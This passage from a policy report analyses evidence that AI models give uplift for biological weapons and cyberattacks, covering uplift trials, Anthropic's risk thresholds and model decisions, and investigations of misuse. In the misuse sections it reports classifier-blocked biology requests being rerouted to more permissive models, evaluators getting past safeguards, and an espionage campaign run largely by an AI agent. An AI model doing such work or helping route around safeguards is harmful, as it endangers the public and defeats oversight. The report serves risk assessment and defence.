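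Anthropic also had the model write five protocols with software tools and no human participant. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols biologists wrote with the model. As in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the human contributed little or nothing to the average written result. A novice who can set up such a run might therefore get a protocol about as good as a biologist's, but would lack the training to carry it out or spot its errors.

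More than a dozen specialists separately tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time. Several thought the model helped most in areas the user knew least about. One warned that this might partly be an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. If so, novices will tend to overrate the help they get. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached CB-1, and applied strong safeguards anyway.

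### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have internet access with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

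The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did, as did five without. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was on the first core task, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059 on a one-sided test for improvement). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference on that task was larger (79.7% with models and 62.5% without) and statistically significant.

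The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps to record how far people got. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the model group. People with models were also more likely to start a task. So the models seem to have helped people start and make progress, without helping many more of them finish in the time allowed.

### Why the written and physical results differ

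One explanation is that the tasks depended on practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing how to do the work by hand. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

But practical skill explains less than it first seems to. Specialists had expected beginners to struggle with the first core task because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group completed it. Some failures that looked like clumsiness in the laboratory began with bad advice.

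In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The second core task began with choosing materials, which a person could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which implied a success rate of 21% at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had both the right materials and the right approach in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

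The 41% success rate is probably too high for the group as a whole, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more skilled in the lab. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, which is an upper estimate. Wrong advice could account for a large share of the failures on this task, which was also the only one that the model group finished less often than the internet group. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better.

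Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. However, heavier users did no better on the first core task. In UK AISI's own laboratory studies, by contrast, novices who consulted the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed, though this could be because keener participants both asked more questions and worked harder. UK AISI says that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but its public report gives no success rates.

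Better advice may not remove the difficulty, because laboratory work involves repeated decisions about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each agent received the records available at the time and had to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both far newer than the models in the laboratory trial, each met about 41% of the criteria based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed. Giving such a hint usually takes an experienced biologist, which is a reason to expect trained users to gain more than novices from the same model.

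Newer evaluations may not involve novices. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), include a simulation that measures how much of a laboratory workflow with harmless organisms the model can carry out on its own. If automated equipment could do the physical work reliably, a user's lack of practical skill would matter much less. But a simulation cannot show that real equipment would work as planned, and most novices have no access to automated equipment.

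### What the null result can exclude

The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to detect anything except a large effect, so the models may still have a smaller one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and the forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, with only nine successes across both groups, so two or three more in either group would have changed the apparent result.

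The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubled odds would mean a success rate of about 12%, up from 6.6% in the internet group, and the trial would have missed an improvement of that size nearly two times out of three.

The confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. The trial was designed to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.15, and forecasters predicted a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out an effect of either size. It did show that beginners with either kind of help complete the core tasks much less often than specialists had expected.

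The researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still the best available estimate of how models of that generation affected beginners' success in a laboratory, and it suggests a modest benefit.

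Since the chances at each step multiply, raising the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 at each of three steps would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. There was little sign of this in the trial, where the estimated factor for completing the core sequence was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. This may be because the same able people tend to succeed at every step, with or without a model.

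The age of the models matters more than the width of the interval. Participants mostly used models available in June 2025, and the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found on the second core task are a kind that newer models make less often. The null result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about late-2026 models. It does not prove that the need for practical skill will keep novices out.

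In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, avoid attention or combine the separate tasks into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. But they were also paid volunteers who worked alone on a fixed schedule and could not study between sessions, whereas a determined group could take a year.

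### Small gains among few people

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines what companies' test results imply about the risk of an attack. An uplift trial estimates only one part of that risk, the change in a person's chance of success. The risk also depends on how many people would try, a number that is unknown and presumably very small.

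Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people in the world attempt an attack with a known agent over a decade, that each has a 0.5% chance of success using the internet, and that each success kills 100,000 people. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If models raise each person's chance by a factor of 1.42, it becomes 0.142. That is about one extra successful attack every 240 years, or 4,200 extra expected deaths per decade. The increase would be 420 deaths per decade if two people made an attempt, and 42,000 if 200 did.

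So a small gain can matter even when few people are willing, provided that one success would be disastrous. The proportional increase is 42% in every case. Other barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials, don't change that percentage, but they reduce the total it applies to. If they are nearly insurmountable, that total is close to zero and the gain hardly matters.

AI models may increase the number of attempts because, as Sandbrink noted, more people may try if the work merely looks easier. If 40 people tried instead of 20, expected successes would double even if the models gave no real help, a larger effect than the 42% gain in skill. The model group's greater readiness to start tasks is only weak evidence of this, because starting a task in a paid study is very different from deciding to commit mass murder. More attempts by beginners would also mean more mistakes for the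 police to notice.

With so few people, who they are also matters a great deal. Suppose that 19 of the 20 are novices with a 0.1% chance each, and one is a trained microbiologist with a 10% chance. The microbiologist then accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected successes. Raising the microbiologist's chance from 10% to 11% adds more risk than raising each novice's chance by 42%, to 0.142%. Hong and colleagues excluded people with substantial laboratory experience, so their trial cannot show how much such a person would gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

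The strongest objection to worrying about novices is that almost nobody both wants to carry out such an attack and would persist through months of failed laboratory work. This is plausible, and it may explain why such attacks have been rare even though a few beginners in the internet group completed difficult tasks without AI. But no uplift trial measures motive. The number of willing people may well be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, while the plausible effect of mid-2025 models ranges from a modest loss to a gain of about two and a half times. A larger trial would narrow the uncertainty about the models' effect, but not the larger uncertainty about how many people are willing.

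Safeguards also reduce the number of people who can use a model's full ability. The laboratory trial and Anthropic's trial removed these safeguards, so they measured the help the models could give rather than the help the public could easily get. UK AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time an expert needed to get around those for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. It expects a novice would need far longer. Safeguards therefore protect better against beginners than against skilled attackers, and they do little for models whose weights anyone can download and alter.

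### Recorded attempts at misuse

Evidence of what people try to do with AI models comes mainly from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says it knows of no private company that had published such evidence before.

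None of the five cases fits the novice threat model. The users were working scientists, several of them with state funding, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The cases drew its attention because they combined dangerous subject matter with concealment. The users reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, often through resellers, and some hid the nature of their work.

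One request concerned a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, blocked the requests. The operator of the platform that sent them then arranged to send such requests to other companies' more permissive models.

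Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers restricted this user to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical and provided limited uplift. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

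The last two cases involved designing venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so they let nearly all of this work through, as intended. Four of the five cases involved altered or newly designed agents. These four are therefore closer to novelty uplift for trained people than to scale uplift for beginners, and safeguards designed around the threat from novices were a poor fit for several of them.

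Novices may still be trying. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, not typical ones, and a beginner who openly asks for a weapon is likely to be refused and so unlikely to be chosen as a case study. Anthropic notes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home would not appear in any company's records.

The report is also limited as evidence of uplift because it has no comparison group. A scientist who could have written the same grant application in a week without Claude saved time, but the conversations don't show whether the research itself went any further. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that biological threats uplifted by Claude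 are imminent.

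## Novel biological weapons: Anthropic's threshold and AI-designed viruses

A team that wants a new biological weapon has to design the agent and find out whether it works, then do everything a known weapon requires. Very few people have the expertise for the design and testing. Anthropic based CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, on the possibility that a model could replace those experts.

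### Who the thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, reached version 3.4 in July. The table summarises its wording for the two thresholds.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities |
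| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain known weapons and use them | Substitutes for a world-leading specialist, so that the team can design a new weapon and deploy it |
| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Anthropic's planned safeguards | Classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, vetting of users who are exempt from them, constant searches for ways around them, and security against theft of the model | Protections at least as strong, covering a wider range of biological work, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats |

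The baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, where the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of specialists. Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number.

The table lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply itself, but its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. At CB-2, it recommends safeguards that even a well-funded attacker would be unlikely to get around reliably, and security roughly at RAND's Level 4, which should stop most attempts at theft by leading state hackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations if its competitors do not.

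CB-2 partly tests for scale uplift, even though the weapon is new. The threshold assumes that some specialists could already help develop such a weapon if a team recruited them. If no willing team has ever recruited one, a model that replaces the specialist makes a new attack possible, but it also gives scale uplift because it does this for every well-funded team at once. Yet a model could design something that no specialist could and still not meet CB-2, if the team needed a specialist for the rest of the work.

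### How CB-2 changed in May 2026

Anthropic's threshold used to depend on whether a model could help actors make and use new biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described those actors as moderately resourced and included expert-backed teams among them. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not yet provide uplift to already well-resourced actors. Under version 3.3 of the policy, in force from May 26, the threshold depends instead on whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise.

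Anthropic (2026) explained briefly on its policy page that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". One can also argue that a threshold based on help might cover every model useful to biologists, since almost any good research assistant gives experts some uplift. If the shortage of top specialists is what has prevented new weapons, the threshold should depend on whether a model relieves that shortage.

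The revised policy is also broader in one respect. The February threat model covered only damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current one includes damage comparable to it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August risk assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change. He considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Doing so could miss cases like one from the invented biological example used earlier. A model that doubled the five expert groups' chance of success with a new agent would add 500,000 expected deaths without replacing any specialists, because these groups already have the ones they need. Such groups are most likely to be state programmes.

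The timing makes the objection stronger. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In February, the company had placed Opus 4.6 below the threshold on the grounds that it did not provide such uplift. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed the threshold, unless the old requirement for damage far beyond COVID-19 ruled it out. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the release, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule to correct it or because the change was convenient. Mowshowitz argues that the bar for changing such rules should be much higher, especially when a company is responding to a pending event.

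### Mythos 5, a close decision

Anthropic released the model in two forms on June 9. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and went to a few trusted partners.

Most of the evidence about novel weapons came from exercises with people. In red teaming, where experts act as attackers, participants called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated. Several told Anthropic that it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do.

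In a separate trial, five teams developed scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing the agent. All five chose the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps. A chemical trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The model helped its group significantly, but the group's plans depended on untested physics and had scale-up problems that the model could not solve.

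The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the problem. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that work of this standard would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

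Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The evidence for this is thin because there were only six teams. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. All the teams also had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. It might have been small in a 16-hour paper exercise.

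The company also ran automated tests with the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics, using unpublished data that the model could not have memorised. In one, the model had to use a few measurements to predict how well various RNA sequences would perform, then design better ones. Its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. In the other test, models had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 did best and, unlike earlier models, still performed well when given misleading training data. Anthropic describes both tests as necessary but insufficient indicators of dangerous ability.

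Anthropic decided on this evidence that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon.

Anthropic's conclusion rested on two weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model was poor at coming up with open-ended ideas. It extended and recombined published work but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans despite flaws it had detected and missing how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real research than on well-defined tests, and that it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work.

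Poor judgement is the more reassuring of the two weaknesses, because a team that cannot tell a sound plan from a flawed one still needs the specialist whom the model is supposed to replace. A lack of new ideas is less reassuring. A weapon can be new simply because it combines published results that nobody has put together before, and Mythos 5 recombined published work well.

Anthropic tightened the safeguards anyway. New classifiers on Fable 5 detect requests involving advanced biological research and pass them to a weaker model, and vetted scientists can apply for fuller access. This is close to what the policy prescribes for a model that has reached CB-2, so the decision mattered less to users than it might seem. These measures do little against theft. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model if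 it made a determined attempt, though it did not believe states were prioritizing this. It judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any earlier model.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues from this decision that when companies add protections before a model crosses a threshold, something other than the threshold is guiding them. It proposes warning levels based on how much a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. Such levels would have suited Mythos 5, which seems to have reduced the need for specialist knowledge much more than the difficulty of producing a biological agent.

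### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic repeated the crop disease exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, and Mythos 5.2 faced a different problem in November.

| Model | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 6 biologists, each paired with a language model expert | Engineered crop disease | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists, each paired with a language model expert | Engineered crop disease | The two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams |
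| Mythos 5.2 | 16 participants | A problem involving viruses that infect bacteria | A specialist team wrote the best report, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

In the September exercise, the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists still did modestly better because they noticed technical details that the model missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes acting on connected pathways.

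Red teamers were less impressed by Mythos 5.1. Two of three chemistry experts gave the model a 3 on the 0-to-4 uplift scale, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it provided nothing useful beyond a textbook. The biologists' median rating was 2, the same as specialists had given Mythos Preview. Research fellows at Anthropic also tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

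Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. It had the same two weaknesses as Mythos 5, and red teaming found two more. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what the cited work had found. Its laboratory plans also presented guesses as firm figures and did not account for limits on space and staff. Only a reader who knows the field is likely to catch such errors. The model also tended to produce the same design regardless of the prompt, which suggests that prompting it repeatedly would not make up for its lack of new ideas.

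The testing may partly explain these weaknesses. Red teamers used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects the faults were worse in that version, and this modestly reduced its confidence in the result. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, and some rated it lower, even though it made modest gains across the full set of tests. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz assumed that the newer model was more capable despite these ratings. If he is right, the biologists' ratings are too noisy to detect a modest improvement.

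Later in September, Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards.

In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either. According to the system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

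The low feasibility scores are less reassuring than they seem, because the specialists' reports also scored no more than 3 out of 10. The task may have been too hard for two working days. Since the experts also did badly, the exercise cannot show whether a model can replace one.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have led to a different one. He also doubted that the method would detect in advance when a model, or a clever user, would overcome these failures. Anthropic publishes benchmarks for its automated tests, and its models have already passed several. The exercises with people carry more weight in the decision, but Anthropic has not published a score for them that would mean CB-2.

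### Small panels and limited test budgets

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

Their main complaint was that the decision depends on the subjective ratings of very few people, perhaps fewer than ten experts. For example, the three chemistry ratings were 3, 3 and 0, which give a median of 3 and an average of 2. A single different reviewer could have changed the average by a full point. The 0 may reflect a different kind of question, a less practised user or a real gap in the model's knowledge, and three ratings are too few to tell which. More experts would help, but the best qualified are by definition scarce, and many are busy.

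The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A million tokens cost about $50 at the public price, much less than several hours of a specialist's time. An attacker with millions of dollars could spend far more than that on the model.

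Anthropic did run the test with a larger budget of 24 hours and two million tokens, and gave the model eight reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget and how much from the reports, but it does show that the model can do better than its standard score. Scores at several budgets would show whether performance was still rising when the test ended.

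The last criticism was the lack of an independent assessment. Outside groups had received a version of the model to study other risks, such as its ability to work autonomously. Several organisations also contributed to the biological tests. Dyno graded the RNA designs, and the consultancy Frontier Design Group took part in the crop disease exercise. But Anthropic disclosed no outside review of its overall judgement on CB-2. Outside review matters more in a close case, because the result depends on how the company weighs each piece of evidence, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. A reviewer with access to the unpublished ratings could check that weighting without running new experiments.

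### Viruses designed with AI

Anthropic could not test its models' biological designs in the laboratory. King and colleagues (2026), writing in *Science*, used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and so are safe to test. They tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

A virus's genome is much harder to design than a single protein, because its genes have to work together for the virus to copy itself. Some of the designs worked, which shows that software can write a complete set of instructions for a functioning virus that does not exist in nature. This also weakens one reason for reassurance in the Mythos decisions, because even if language models are poor at new ideas, AI agents can now operate specialised biological software that proposes new sequences.

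These viruses are new instances of a known type, in the terms used earlier for novel attacks. Their sequences are new, but they do what natural bacteriophages do and pose no direct threat to people, so the experiment does not demonstrate a new kind of harm. A new sequence can easily be less effective than a natural one, and most of the designed sequences did not work at all.

The success rate of about one in 18 also shows how much work the software left to specialists, who had to choose a suitable virus, decide which designs were worth making, build them and recognise which ones worked. Bacteriophages make this unusually easy because they are small, biologists have studied them for decades, and bacteria grow quickly and safely in a dish. No comparable test exists for whether a new virus would spread among people, and a team that could not tell which of its designs worked would gain little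 from having hundreds.

The people involved in the study were the kind of specialists CB-2 assumes a team would have to recruit, so it is good evidence that AI extends what experts can do but weak evidence that it replaces them. A similar result from a team of competent biologists with no experience of designing genomes, using a general-purpose model to choose and run the tools, would be stronger evidence of replacement. The November exercise with Mythos 5.2 also involved bacteriophages, but its participants wrote reports and did not make any viruses.

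### Whether novelty or access matters more

Some people think new agents account for most biological risk because a single one could cause more harm than any known agent. Natural pathogens evolve to reproduce, which doesn't require maximising harm to people, but a designer could aim for harm directly. Existing defences may also fail against a new agent. On this view, even a very small chance of an attack with a new agent can outweigh a much larger chance of an attack with a familiar one.

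Others answer that known agents are already severe enough, so the number of people who can use them matters more. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. CB-2 is defined by the severity of COVID-19, a level that a natural virus has already reached. Novel weapons also have all the bottlenecks of known ones plus those of research and development, as Anthropic points out. The same team will therefore nearly always be less likely to succeed with a new agent than with a known one.

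A new agent would have to be much deadlier to make up for this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups could attempt an attack with a known agent and only two could attempt one with a new agent, each with a tenth of the chance of success. The new agent then has to kill 500 times as many people to produce the same expected harm. If the known agent kills 10,000 people, the new one has to kill five million, which is conceivable. If the known agent is contagious and kills a million, the new one has to kill 500 million. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which known agents an attacker could realistically obtain and spread. Someone thinking of toxins or non-contagious bacteria will worry more about novelty than someone thinking of pandemic viruses.

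In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty. The difference may reflect Anthropic's safeguards more than the size of the two threats, which would make it weak support for the first view. The ratings took safeguards into account, and Anthropic had classifiers against known weapons, while for novel ones it was only monitoring what its models could do.

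For now, access to existing expertise seems to matter more than novelty for groups without state support. They would struggle to complete even a known attack, and the Mythos evaluations suggest that a new one still requires expert judgement that they lack. States and other teams with specialists already have much of this expertise, so novelty matters more for them. The revised CB-2 also covers these actors least well, and they have the best chance of stealing a model.

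The two risks overlap because production and release are bottlenecks for both known and new agents. A model that made these steps easier would immediately increase the danger from known agents and raise the chance that a team with a new design could use it. Better design help affects only new agents, and it adds little risk while production or release still fails.

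## Known cyberattacks run by more people, more often

Few people attempt biological attacks, but thousands already make a living from cybercrime. Most of their attempts cost little, and someone who fails can soon try another victim. A model that makes each attacker somewhat more productive could therefore add many attacks, even if none of them used a new method.

In this threat model, people who previously lacked the skill start carrying out attacks, each existing gang handles more victims, and both go after targets that once were not worth the effort.

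### Targets that were not worth the effort

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft security researcher Cormac Herley divided attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. A scalable attack, such as one phishing email sent to a long list of addresses, costs little more for a million recipients than for a thousand. A targeted attack takes time for each victim, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth much more than average, and has to recognise them before doing the work. Everyone else is fairly safe from targeted attacks, even with weak security, because attacking them would lose money.

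A targeted attack is profitable if the chance of success multiplied by the takings exceeds the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs $2,000 in a hacker's time and succeeds one time in ten. Attacks are then profitable only against firms that would yield more than $20,000. If there are 1,000 such firms, yielding $100,000 each on average, attacking them all produces 100 successes and $10 million. Now suppose AI cuts the cost to $200. Any firm that would yield more than $2,000 becomes worth attacking, which might add 19,000 smaller firms yielding $5,000 each. Successes rise from 100 to 2,000, but takings rise only from $10 million to $19.5 million.

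So twenty times as many victims would bring in less than twice as much money. Victims' losses could grow faster than the criminals' income, since a small clinic that pays a $5,000 ransom may also lose a week of work. Even so, cheaper attacks mostly add smaller victims, so this part of scale uplift is more likely to produce widespread damage than a single catastrophe.

A 2016 hack of the taxi company Uber shows how many easy targets can go unused. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes how two criminals hired a programmer to test leaked passwords against GitHub, a website where companies store their software code, and ended up with more than 100,000 working logins. They ranked the organisations by the popularity of their websites and started with Uber, which came top. By the time of their arrest, they had used only one other login. They had more logins than they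 had time to use, and the ranking was a quick way to guess which organisations were worth the effort, as Herley's targeted attacker has to do.

There is now an estimate of what that time costs when AI agents do the work. The consultancy NorForge studied criminals using Cairn, a free program that uses AI models to work out how to achieve a user's goal. According to Sanabria's summary, the attacks cost about $4.17 per target, or roughly $50 per successful break-in, and about 90% failed. At that price, trying all 100,000 logins from the Uber case would cost about $417,000, and the attacker would break even by taking an average of $50 per success. The comparison is rough because someone who already has a working login should succeed more often than Cairn's users did.

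The figure also leaves out the work of turning access into money. Criminals have to negotiate the ransom or find a buyer for the data, then launder the proceeds. If they still do this by hand, it will become the new bottleneck, and profitable attacks will increase much less than break-ins. Stolen records also sell for less when more of them are for sale.

### What investigators have seen

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a state-backed operation that used Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic described more recent operations in September 2026, in the threat report that also covered biological misuse, and Google Threat Intelligence Group did so the same month in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

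| Investigation | Who the actors were | What the AI did | Was any technique new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | A state-backed group able to build its own attack system | Most of the operation, from scouting networks to stealing data | No, but the AI linked the steps together by itself |
| 832 banned accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | People of widely varying skill | Mostly wrote and disguised malicious software, with more work inside victims' networks over time | Every recorded action fitted an existing category |
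| Anthropic's cases, December 2025 to August 2026 | State spies, criminal gangs, students and a lone activist | Scouting, break-ins, tool-building and sorting stolen data | No new type of attack, but some newly found flaws |
| Google's cases, April to June 2026 | Criminals and state-backed groups | Scanning, collecting passwords and fixing errors along the way | No, but the attacks were faster and needed less supervision |

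In the espionage campaign, a Chinese-backed group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source security-testing tools.

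Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in this campaign, about as many as each of dozens of actors they rated as medium risk had used. They still gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, because the model carried out the steps and decided what to do next. Although this was a new way to organise an attack, it was scale uplift, because human teams could already do every part of the work. The low success rate matters less than it would for a human team, since each failure took little of anyone's time.

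In a broader study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions. All of them fitted the catalogue, but this is weak evidence that nothing was new, because an unknown technique would have no entry and would probably be recorded under the nearest heading. The researchers noted that the catalogue has no entry for an AI system directing a whole attack.

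About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. But use was shifting towards work inside victims' systems. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that searches for valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%.

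Over the same period, the share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The risk score adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so it measures how worrying a case is rather than how likely the attack was to work. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also studied only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and those accounts may not be typical.

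Anthropic's September report shows most clearly what one operator can now handle. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Another criminal found a method that worked against one AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against about thirty in roughly four days.

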